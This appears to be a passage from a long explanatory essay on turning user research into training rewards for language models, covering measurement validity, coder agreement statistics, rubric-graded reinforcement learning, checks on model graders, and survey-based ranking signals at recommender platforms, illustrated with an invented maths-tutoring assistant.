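Some of these tests check the definition and others check the instrument, and it helps to distinguish them. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), a shorter predecessor of *Position*, quotes Adcock and Collier's warning that if a concept has several competing meanings, a test of validity against it may give a different answer for each one. Researchers should therefore compare the graders' scores with the written definition, and the definition with the transcripts.

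Content validity depends partly on how the indicators are combined. If the team had added L and (1 − F) instead of multiplying them, a refusal to help when there was no deadline would have earned one point out of two, even though every indicator was correct.

A panel can put a number on whether a criterion belongs at all. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, use a ratio that C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. If n of N panel members call a criterion essential, its content validity ratio is

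CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Eight votes out of ten give a score of 0.6, five give 0, and fewer than five give a negative score. Aich and colleagues use a panel of five expert personas simulated by a language model. This is cheap, but actual users should vote on criteria that come from user research. Aich and colleagues also found that merging several criteria into one makes the remaining criteria look more relevant on average, so a team that tracks only average relevance could improve its figures by writing worse criteria.

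The session-length measure in the Microsoft Design case would have failed such tests. The team had a background concept (engagement) and an instrument (a timer) but apparently no definition connecting them, so it counted confused users as engaged. A predictive test would have been easy to run, because engaged users should finish more tasks or come back sooner.

The evidence for this story is thin. Microsoft Design doesn't name the team or the product, and it doesn't give the number of interviews or any figures for task completion, the measure that replaced session length. The only result it reports is a drop in repeat queries, which could also happen if users gave up. Microsoft Design was arguing for including user researchers in AI teams, so it had a reason to choose a case that makes them look good. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it matters more in AI products because, as Microsoft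 Design notes, behavioural data is often used for both evaluation and training. The same mistake would then affect both the reward and the test that should have caught it.

### Agreement between coders

Agreement between analysts can't establish that a measure is valid, because two analysts who read the same session timer will always get the same number. Agreement is still worth measuring when people do the scoring. The statistic for this is inter-rater reliability, which measures how much two or more people agree when they label the same material separately.

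Simple percentages overstate agreement because some of it happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two graders check 100 of the invented assistant's answers. Both pass 80 and both fail 4. On the other 16, each grader passes 8 that the other fails. They agree on 84% of the answers, but because each passes 88%, they would be expected to agree on about 79% by chance (0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79). Kappa is therefore only 0.24.

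The choice of statistic can change whether agreement looks high or low. Halpin's *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* compares several, including Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. For these 100 answers, AC1 is about 0.80, while kappa is low largely because nearly all of them pass. A team should pick its statistic before it sees the scores, and read the sixteen disputed answers whatever the result.

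The usual thresholds for agreement between annotators are conventions. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, cite a popular 1977 scale that labels values of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though its creators described the bands as "clearly arbitrary". Maurya and colleagues found agreement of 0.65 among four trained annotators, who each made 544 judgements of tutor replies. That figure pools eight qualities, including tone and coherence, so it doesn't show how well the annotators agreed on whether a tutor had revealed the answer.

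Many qualitative researchers don't calculate agreement between coders. McDonald and colleagues reviewed 251 qualitative papers from two leading conferences on human-computer interaction, and only 32 (12.7%) reported it. Researchers can have principled reasons for leaving it out. In some traditions, codes are working notes for developing a theory, so nobody needs to reproduce them. A researcher who spent months with participants may understand a remark that a second coder, reading only the transcript, will misread. Pressure to agree can also lead coders to drop an interpretation that only one of them sees, and some feminist researchers object that this favours dominant perspectives.

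For *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues ran workshops with 12 researchers who use language models in their work. Two of the team grouped the material separately and then discussed their differences instead of calculating agreement, because they wanted to keep several interpretations of the participants' values in view.

These objections are convincing while researchers are developing themes, but much less so once a team has fixed a definition and wants graders to apply it to thousands of answers. If two graders score the same answer differently, the reward depends on which grader received it. McDonald and colleagues also recommend measuring agreement when coders apply predetermined codes, split a large dataset between them or report counts. A team can reasonably skip measuring agreement for its interviews and require it for its graders, as long as it doesn't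 drop a theme merely because only one coder noticed it.

### Where each finding belongs

Some findings work better as a hard limit, an interface feature, written guidance for the model or a check before launch than as part of the reward, even when they can be turned into well-defined criteria. The choice depends mainly on whether the finding has exceptions and whether a grader could observe it in a single conversation.

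The reward suits behaviour that a grader can observe and that the team wants more of while also pursuing other goals. The invented finding about the last step fits because it has an exception and must be weighed against other goals. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), an earlier design for an AI tutor, adds teaching quality to the student's success with a weight λ. At λ = 0, only correct solutions count, so the tutor would probably give away many answers. *PEARL* (2026) also scores control of answer leakage as one of several qualities, and its judge takes the student's current understanding into account.

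A hard limit suits behaviour that should be ruled out however good the rest of the response is. Macina and colleagues trained tutors on conversations with a simulated student, a language model that then attempted a similar problem without access to the tutor's words. The tutor was rewarded for the student's improvement, provided that everything it stated was correct and it didn't hand over the solution. A tutor that broke either condition received a penalty instead. When they removed both conditions, the tutor handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, with the same simulated learning gain. Handing over the solution didn't raise the tutor's reward, but it no longer lowered it either, so training didn't discourage it.

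Correctness would be a sensible limit for the invented assistant, since one confident error damages trust. Banning full solutions would not be sensible, because fourteen of the twenty pupils want them the evening before a deadline.

Other findings concern the product's features, or whether to use the model at all, rather than the model's text. Participants in workshops run by Arzberger and colleagues proposed a map showing which regions an answer draws on, a way to rewind a conversation and daily limits on use. Some thought the right response was not to use the model. Scoring answers can't add a rewind feature. The invented pupils' complaint about long explanations may belong here too, since a "show more" button would let each pupil choose how much to read, and the team wouldn't have to find one correct length.

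Written guidance is useful for cases the definition doesn't cover. The team couldn't define the last step of an essay, but it can write that pupils want to feel they finished the work themselves, and give a few examples. If the guidance is part of the instructions the assistant receives with each conversation, the team can revise it without retraining. But the model may apply the guidance in ways nobody intended, and the team will only find out by reading its answers.

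Findings about effects over time usually need a launch check. Gaebler and colleagues left deliberate underperformance out of their scored items because a single response can't reveal it without a baseline for what the model can do, but sometimes a second response is enough. To detect sycophancy, their grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response and checks whether the model's judgement has changed. The invented team could test the deadline exception similarly, by sending the same question with and without a due date. Lost trust is harder to test because the team would have to follow a trial group for several weeks.

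Training can change the behaviour a finding describes even if the finding is left out of the reward. Good tutors gradually withdraw support, for example by setting independent work, but the tutoring models that Macina and colleagues trained did this less after training than before. The reward was based on a single problem, and the benefit of withdrawing support comes after that problem. A launch check therefore has to cover behaviours that the reward leaves out, including ones the model handled well before training.

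Some findings must be addressed in more than one part of the system. For example, the score for the last step can use D reliably only if the interface asks pupils for the due date.

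## Writing criteria as rules or rubrics that a language model grades

The invented team wrote its guide to "the last step" for human graders, who can't score the hundreds of thousands of answers in a training run. Instead, a language model usually reads each answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. Researchers mostly call the criteria a rubric when they apply to a single prompt, and rules, or a rule-based reward, when one list covers a whole domain, such as questions about mental health. The reward is calculated in nearly the same way for both.

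### From verdicts to a training update

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y)

Here c_k is the kth criterion, w_k is its weight, and s is the grader's verdict on answer y to prompt x, usually 1 for met and 0 for unmet. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the sum by the total weight, so a perfect answer scores 1 whether its rubric has seven criteria or twenty.

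Suppose a pupil sends the invented assistant the equation 3x + 5 = 20 and mentions no deadline. The rubric for this prompt has three criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 1. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses these weights for critical, major and minor criteria. The model writes four answers.

| Answer | Shows working without errors (5) | Reaches 3x = 15 and leaves x = 5 to the pupil (3) | At most 60 words (1) | Reward | Reward minus group average |
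|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, stops at 3x = 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.33 |
| Short, full solution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Long, stops at 3x = 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | +0.22 |
| Short, adds 5 by mistake and stops at 3x = 25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 | −0.56 |

Gunjal and colleagues have the model write 16 answers to each prompt. Their training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer's reward with the group's average, which is 0.67 here. It makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The full solution's reward equals the average, so training on this group neither encourages nor discourages it.

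*CoCA* (2026) splits that difference into a share for each criterion. Each share is the criterion's weight times the gap between the answer's verdict and the group's average verdict, divided by the total weight. The long answer gains 0.14 for correct working and 0.17 for leaving the last step, and loses 0.08 for its length. Standard training applies the sum of these shares, +0.22, to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, so the padding that lost the length point becomes more likely along with everything else. The model can still learn to be brief, but only because short answers that are otherwise just as good score higher.

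If every answer in a group meets a criterion, that criterion has no effect on the update. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend leaving out basic criteria that any existing model would pass, which makes sense for a rubric that ranks models. But training changes the model, and a criterion that every answer meets at the start begins to matter once some answers fail it. A team with the resources to grade these extra criteria should keep the ones that cover behaviour its users care about.

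The way the grader works also limits what a criterion can contain. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit that asks the grader about each criterion in a separate call, so that a good impression on one doesn't affect the others. The grader can also reply that it cannot assess a criterion, and the team decides how to count that. If the pupil's question is about an essay and the grader can't tell what the last step is, skipping the criterion gives an otherwise perfect answer 6 out of 6, while treating it as unmet gives 6 out of 9. The choice matters most when the grader can assess the criterion for some answers in a group but not for others.

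Tkachenko and colleagues show their grader only the answer and one criterion, without the prompt, so it can't apply a criterion like "gives the full solution if the work is due soon". A rubric for a single prompt doesn't need the condition, because its writer can check whether the pupil mentioned a deadline and then write either "gives x = 5" or "leaves x = 5 to the pupil". This helps with findings that have exceptions, provided the prompt contains the information needed to tell whether an exception applies.

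Having a language model grade answers against a rubric can be cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model for 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step, eight answers to each prompt and about seven criteria per prompt. The roughly 95,000 verdicts cost about $12. The average rubric score on the prompts they monitored rose from 0.756 to 0.795. However, they used those same prompts to pick the best version of the model. When a different grader scored fresh answers, the gain was only 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

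### Checking the grader

Rao and Callison-Burch found that the choice of grader mattered more than any other setting they varied. On 80 test conversations, Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference label 60% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 51% and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 19%. Most of the criteria used graded scales. On the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, Gemini-3-Flash reached 87% in a separate run.

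Gemini-3-Flash graded too generously on average, whereas *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found model graders stricter than human experts. Being equally harsh with every answer does little damage because training compares answers within a group, but a grader that is harsher with short answers would teach the model to write longer ones. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) shows that independent errors partly cancel across criteria, but a bias against short answers wouldn't cancel because it would affect many criteria in the same direction.

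In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed either the answer or the criterion and found that graders often didn't change their verdict. The researchers could also partly predict verdicts from the rubric's wording alone. Some of that predictability is harmless, since most answers meet an easy criterion. But a grader that gives the same verdict on an answer and its opposite can't be relying much on the answer.

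*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that would catch this. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data and so has an interest in careful rubrics. The person who writes a criterion grades one answer by hand and confirms that the model grader agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips and confirms that the grader's verdict flips too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader flagged "his heart". The writer had to specify the repetition of stressed initial consonant sounds before the grader's verdicts were correct for both versions of the answer.

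For the invented assistant, the grader should pass an answer that ends at 3x = 15 and fail the same answer with "x = 5" added at the end. Two human graders disagreed on the answer that ends "Now divide both sides by 3". That answer should be added to the same tests once pupils have said which verdict is right.

### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, compared rubric rewards with simpler ones. For each of about 20,000 medical prompts, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They tested the trained models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores health answers against criteria written by physicians. The table shows the scores. Where a reward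 needed prompt-specific rubrics, the scores are for the rubrics GPT-4o wrote.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The same generic criteria for every prompt, points added | 0.247 |
| One rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 0.249 |
| Prompt-specific rubric, points added | 0.298 |
| One rating from 1 to 10, by comparison with a reference answer | 0.316 |
| Prompt-specific rubric, one overall rating from 1 to 10 | 0.319 |

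Generic criteria did no better than no criteria, but criteria that listed what a good answer to the particular question contains did help. Turning interview themes into a single list ("clear", "not too long", "encouraging") and applying it to every prompt may therefore not help either.

The best result came from giving the grader the whole rubric and letting it choose an overall rating, so adding points isn't clearly the right way to combine verdicts. Adding points does show which criterion produced the score, which a single rating doesn't. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object to adding points because different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward, and they propose an alternative.

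The evidence has limits. The ordering was less clear on a graduate-level science test, where the model trained by adding up points from GPT-4o's rubrics scored 0.303, the same as the untrained model. HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, so training on rubrics is practice for that kind of test. Nobody in the experiment asked patients which answers they preferred.

### Who should write the rubric

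In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on rubrics written by physicians and others on rubrics written by a language model. The model trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 0.348. Those trained on the language model's rubrics scored 0.359 when the language model had seen a reference answer and 0.320 when it hadn't. On this evidence, who writes the criteria matters little as long as the writer knows what a good answer looks like.

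Later work suggests a larger role for people in writing the criteria. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human judgement of which was better. They favoured difficult cases, such as pairs in which the worse answer was longer or sounded more confident. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Gemini-3-Flash picked the better answer 56.4% of the time with no rubric, 58.0% with a rubric it had written itself and 85.3% with the human one. Across seven models, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with the models' own. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, since the benchmark favours misleading pairs.

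One of their cases resembles the third finding about the invented pupils, that pupils lose trust after a single confident error. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years and gives no interest rate. Under the human rubric, the assistant should ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so the grader accepted an answer that assumed 3% and rejected one that asked for the rate. Training on that rubric would teach an assistant to guess confidently.

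*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics by how often their scores agreed with experts' choices between two long research reports. A general rubric written by people agreed 48.8% of the time, no better than chance, while rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each question agreed 60.8% of the time. This is compatible with the *RubricBench* result, because the human rubrics there were specific to each prompt.

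Writing a rubric by hand for every training prompt takes a lot of work, so Lv and colleagues trained a model to write them. Sixteen experts first compared pairs of reports on 5,651 questions, with three votes on each pair. The researchers then rewarded the model mainly when its rubric gave the higher score to the report the experts preferred. The trained model's rubrics did this for 65.7% of pairs. The researchers treat 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agree with each other, as a practical ceiling. That seems too low, because the target is the majority of three votes, and by their own figures an expert's vote matches the panel's majority about 86% of the time.

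Rubrics that a model writes from the prompt alone can make a judge less accurate. In one comparison in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), they lowered accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%, while repeatedly refined rubrics raised it to 72.4%. Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI, another supplier of training data, have one of the newest refinement methods. It drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. It then looks for missing criteria, partly by writing deliberately bad answers that the rubric might fail to penalize, and removes misleading criteria. The resulting scores correlate only moderately with those from expert rubrics (0.43 on average, where 1 would be the same ranking), and the researchers recommend that experts always review the rubrics.

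Their removal step could delete what a user study discovered, because it drops any criterion that the weaker model meets more often than the stronger one by over ten percentage points. Suppose a rubric includes "Leaves x = 5 to the pupil", and the stronger model usually solves 3x + 5 = 20 to the end, while the weaker one often stops at 3x = 15. If the gap is large enough, the step would remove that criterion as a mistake. The method assumes that a more capable model gives people more of what they want, and user research is most useful where that assumption is false.

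None of these experiments started from interviews. A team with research findings could give them to a model as notes when it drafts a rubric for each prompt, have pupils and teachers correct a sample of the rubrics, and prevent criteria based on the findings from being removed automatically. Tkachenko and colleagues allow for such notes in the drafting step, but they tested other reference material.

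### How specific a criterion should be

The standard advice is to test one thing per criterion. Mehta and colleagues think this is harmful if applied literally, and aim for the smallest unit that still means something. For example, splitting "Reaches 3x = 15 and leaves x = 5 to the pupil" into two criteria would again let a refusal to help earn points, because a refusal also leaves x = 5 to the pupil.

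A criterion can also be specific about the wrong thing. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. Criteria based on the words of the request would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. The people writing the criteria therefore first restate what the user wants and why. User research should be good at supplying the user's reasons, which are often in a transcript but rarely in a prompt.

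The best number of criteria seems to depend on the task. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the same model with rubrics of four sizes. The largest, with 40 to 50 constraints, did best on two of three search tasks, and the smallest, with five to eight, did best on all three tests of expert knowledge. The differences were mostly a few points, and the trend wasn't smooth, since the second-smallest size did much worse than the others on one search task. Adding criteria can help if they are good. In *RubricBench*, Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two human criteria per prompt to 85.3% with eight. Shan and Shao add that smaller graders may need more precise rubrics than larger ones, so a team that switches to a smaller grader may have to rewrite its criteria.

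### Chain of Alignment

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to covering the whole process of turning what people want into a number. Konya and colleagues start from the idea that a person's rating of an answer reflects both what the person wants to happen and whether they think the answer would bring it about. In their example, Alice rates replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, so she prefers the replies she thinks make survival more likely. Because she has no medical training, she may favour the wrong replies even though her aim is good.

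In simplified notation, the value that person h places on answer y is

V(h, y) ≈ Σ_j v(h, j) · Δp_h(j | y)

where v(h, j) is how much the person values objective j, and Δp_h(j | y) is how much the person believes the answer changes the chance of achieving it. Suppose two invented pupils both want to pass Friday's test and value that at 1. One believes that a full solution raises the chance of passing by 0.10 and the other that it lowers it by 0.10. Their ratings are +0.10 and −0.10, which look like a difference in taste and average to zero. If their teacher estimates the effect at −0.05 and the team uses that figure for both, the disagreement disappears. Konya and colleagues therefore ask the public about objectives and ask experts which behaviour would achieve them.

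They tried this on three kinds of mental health prompts: requests for information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 300 members of the US public first discussed in an online dialogue what a chatbot should achieve, avoid and respect. They produced more than 1,000 statements, and GPT-4 condensed those with broad support into draft objectives. Seven mental health experts revised the wording. Another 300 or so members of the public then voted, and objectives were kept if they had over 75% support overall and enough support in every population group. Each kind of prompt ended up with five to seven each of good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. One good outcome for high-risk situations was that the user avoids impulsive actions.

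Between 96% and 98% of voters supported each set. An earlier, similar process, which asked people to agree on a policy for the chatbot's behaviour, had reached 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect that support rose because they separated aims from predictions. That's plausible, but broad aims also attract support because they leave out the trade-offs, and few people would oppose avoiding impulsive actions in a crisis. The sample was also unusually keen on AI, with 29% more excited than concerned about it, compared with 10% in a national survey.

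Seven mental health experts then helped write the rules. GPT-4 drafted some rules from example replies that the experts had explained, and the experts proposed others. After the rules were merged and edited, each kind of prompt had 9 to 27 of them. Under one rule, the chatbot must never say that a recommendation "will" improve a symptom, because the user might form a false picture of mental health.

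Several experts judged whether each rule would help, hurt or not affect each objective. The weight of a rule for one objective is the share who answered "help" minus the share who answered "hurt". If five of seven experts say a rule helps and one says it hurts, the weight is 4/7, or about 0.57. The rule's overall weight, w_r, is the average of its weights across all the objectives for that kind of prompt. The overall weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, with an average of 0.35.

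A model grader, GPT-4o, rated how well a reply followed each applicable rule on a five-point scale from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). With g_r for that rating, the reward is

R(x, y) = Σ w_r · g_r / Σ w_r

If a reply breaks a rule with weight 0.65 and follows one with weight 0.13, the reward is (−0.65 + 0.13) / 0.78 ≈ −0.67, whereas a plain average of the two ratings is 0. If the reply also follows a third rule of average weight, 0.35, the reward is −0.17 / 1.13 ≈ −0.15 and the plain average is +0.33, so weighting changes whether the reply is scored as good or bad.

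To test the reward, mental health experts rated how well 65 replies served the objectives. The reward's scores had a correlation of 0.841 with the experts' average ratings. Its AUC for distinguishing replies the experts judged positively from those they judged negatively was 0.964, which means it ranks a random positively judged reply above a random negatively judged one about 96% of the time.

The weights contributed little to this. When the researchers set them all to 1, the correlation was 0.833, and with only 65 replies the difference isn't statistically significant. How strongly experts supported a rule had a weak negative correlation with how useful the rule was for predicting the ratings (−0.17 on average), while the rule's judged effect on the objectives had a weak positive one (0.23). These figures are noisy because there were so few rules, but they give some reason to ask experts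 what a rule would achieve instead of whether they like it.

Konya and colleagues tested the reward without training a model on it. The 65 replies came from models that hadn't been trained to score well on these rules, and a correlation on such replies may not hold after training that raises the score and exploits gaps in the rules. The experts who wrote the rules and the experts who rated the replies were all predicting whether the objectives would be met. The method replaces the public's predictions with those of better-informed people, but Konya and colleagues didn't follow any users to check whether the predictions were right.

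The separation also suits some findings better than others. A teacher can predict better than a pupil whether full solutions lead to worse test results. But if the objective is for pupils to feel they finished the work themselves, pupils know best whether an answer achieves it, so asking them is better than relying on an expert's guess.

### Rules against principles

The main objection to rules is that they fail in cases their authors didn't foresee. Suppose a pupil solves 3x + 5 = 20, gets x = 6 and asks whether that's right. Under the rule "leaves x = 5 to the pupil", an answer that gives the correct result loses points, which seems fair. But if the pupil gets x = 5 and asks the same question, the rule penalises the assistant for confirming it, and training would make the assistant evasive with pupils who have already solved the problem. Someone who knew only the principle, that pupils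 want to feel they finished the work themselves, would handle both cases.

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave around five values, including honesty and care. It retires much of the detailed guidance on style but keeps firm boundaries. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. This is good evidence that one large developer is moving towards principles, but weaker evidence about rewards, because developers still have to turn a description of intended behaviour into scores before a model can train on it.

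Konya and colleagues respond to the argument for principles that even when the public chooses a principle, the grader may set the standard. For example, developers have compared answers using the principle "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which leaves the grader to decide which qualities are good. The results from *RubricBench* support this reply, because graders without a rubric often disagreed with people about which answer was better, at least on the difficult pairs tested. The seven models agreed with human choices between 39% and 57% of the time without a rubric, and between 73% and 85% of the time with specific human criteria.

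The experiments by Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a grader is good at weighing criteria it has been given but bad at supplying its own. Asking for an overall rating with prompt-specific criteria gave the best result in their comparison, and asking for one without criteria gave one of the worst.

This favours using both. *OpenRubrics* (2025) combines them within each rubric, using hard rules for what the prompt explicitly demands and principles for less tangible qualities. In Shan and Shao's more general account, a constitution sets out what matters before anyone has seen the prompt, and a rubric applies it to that prompt. For the invented assistant, the team could keep the pupils' wish to finish the work themselves as the principle and derive the criteria for each prompt from it. On the prompt where the pupil has already found x = 5, the criterion would be "confirms that the result is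 correct". The team should then check the derivation by showing pupils a sample of prompts with their criteria, starting with those on which the grader most often answered that it could not assess a criterion.

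## Asking short survey questions at scale and predicting the answers

A model that grades answers against a rubric judges them on the users' behalf. Companies that run social media and video apps have long used another method, which is to ask the users themselves. These companies rely on recommender systems, software that decides which posts or videos each person sees. They can't ask everyone about everything, so they work in four steps:

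1. Researchers find a question worth asking, ideally from interviews.
2. The app puts the question to a small random sample of users, each time about one particular item.
3. A model trained on the answers predicts what any user would say about any item.
4. The prediction enters the score that ranks the items.

The model in the third step is close to a reward model. *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a study of the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, describes its model in those terms.

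### From a draft question to a ranking score

*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes all four steps at Meta. The researchers wanted to know whether a video gives people a reason to come back, so they drafted a question asking how likely users were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They tested it in half-hour sessions with eight people who thought aloud as they answered. They asked participants what the question meant to them, which video they had in mind, how they chose a rating and whether the options were easy to use. About seven in eight could reliably tell the question apart from two similar ones. The interviews checked that people understood the question, but the idea for it came from a psychological theory that intentions predict behaviour.

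The researchers then collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The question appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones the user had skipped. They trained a simple model to tell "likely" answers from "unlikely" ones, using inputs such as the platform's existing predictions of what the user would do. They left out neutral answers because including them made the model less accurate.

In the ranking, a video gets a fixed bonus if the predicted probability of a "likely" answer is above 0.76 and a penalty if it is below 0.38. The penalty grows as the probability falls. Between the two thresholds, where the prediction is less confident, the video's score doesn't change. The researchers set the bonus threshold so that about 80% of the videos above it would deserve the bonus. They aimed for 60% at the penalty threshold, so about four in ten penalties would be mistaken.

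TikTok uses a plainer formula. In Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, the final score is

score = Σ w_i · p_i + other terms

where p_i is the predicted probability of a particular survey answer, w_i is its weight, and the other terms include predicted likes and follows.

### Why clicks and watch time are not enough

Companies can collect clicks and watch time from every user for free, so they need a reason to run surveys as well. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives one, using a mathematical model. In its example, a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes that somebody will take it away.

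In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. After each item, the deliberate self still has something to gain from the session with probability q. With probability p, the item triggers the impulse to see one more, and the user carries on whatever the deliberate self wants. While the deliberate self is still interested, each item is worth v on average. Time spent elsewhere is worth W per item. The average session length T and the deliberate self's average net benefit S are

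T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the deliberate self doesn't open the app at all. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length T | Net benefit S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Even harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

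The company sees only T, the session length. Two changes to the content each lengthen the average session from two items to five, but one raises the user's benefit from 4 to 10 and the other cuts it to 1. If the company treats the longer sessions as a success and pushes p a little further, the user suddenly quits.

Long sessions can also mean that users need more time to get what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would do. This is closer to what happened with the confused users in the Microsoft Design case.

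A survey can distinguish users who wanted everything they consumed from users who found the content hard to put down. For example, a user who wanted two items but consumed five could say so. Surveys produce far less data than behaviour does, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to find out what kind of content a platform has. They warn against simply minimising unwanted time, because people who never open the app spend no unwanted time on it.

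The model is theoretical and treats the deliberate self's wishes as the real ones. A survey helps only if the deliberate self answers it, but the impulsive self may well answer a question that pops up seconds after a video.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) also gives direct evidence that behaviour is a poor guide to users' interests. It describes a survey that asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Surveyed users agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by the platform's earlier rules. A small model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%, and raised the share of true matches found from 45.4% to 66.1%.

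### What platforms had learned by 2024

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a one-day workshop of 18 people from industry and research, held because companies had published little about these methods. Five of the seven large platforms represented were already using item-level surveys of this kind. YouTube had described the practice in 2019.

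An advantage of these surveys is that an app can pick respondents at random, which gives every user an equal chance of being asked, though some may not answer. By contrast, a small fraction of users produces most of the likes and comments, and some people report or block content strategically to influence what others see.

The predictions were weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variance. Some of the remaining variance is noise in individual answers that no model could predict. Weak predictions can still be useful because a recommender system only has to choose well on average. If predictions and answers follow a bell curve, answers for the top tenth of items by prediction will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean (0.2 × 1.755).

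A weak predictor is riskier as a reward for a chatbot than for a video recommender system, because training can push a chatbot towards answers unlike any that users have rated, whereas the recommender picks from existing videos.

Platforms also run user-level surveys, which ask about a person's experience or attitudes overall. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking rarely moved these measures enough to detect. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had received a major ranking change with users who had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing. Effects on these measures were typically below 0.05 standard deviations. A company needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about five times as many for an effect of 0.022.

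Narrower questions did better. One platform found it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but could hardly raise general wellbeing. User-level answers are also hard to use as a reward, because one answer covers weeks of outputs and doesn't show which of them caused it. The invented pupils' loss of trust after a confident error is a user-level finding of this kind.

### Choosing the question

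Small changes in wording can affect the answers a lot. Workshop participants had often seen large differences in the answers between asking whether a post makes the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. The same was true of "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?"

Some questions are too easy to agree with. Several participants said that on five-point scales it was hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5. If 19 of 20 pupils say that an answer was worth their time, a model that always predicts "yes" is right 95% of the time but can't rank the answers. YouTube tried a scale on which four of the five options were positive, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", so that users could distinguish excellent from acceptable.

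Even an imperfect question can be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Facebook hadn't asked users to identify misinformation, but their judgments of what was worth their time apparently partly reflected accuracy. The test was short and covered only political content.

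Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with measures of misinformation it already had. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite a 2023 piece by Cunningham for this claim, point out that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial decision. Agreement with an existing measure is normally evidence that a question is valid, but it is much weaker evidence when the company chose the question because of that agreement. If a team tries ten unrelated questions and each has a 5% chance of matching its measure by luck, the chance that at least one matches is about 40%. Even if the match is real, the users' answers may add little to what the company already believed.

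Bakhshi and colleagues judged their question by whether it predicted behaviour. They built a model that predicts whether a user will return the next day, then added the answer from one survey question at a time as an input.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% |
| Likelihood of returning | 83.0% |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
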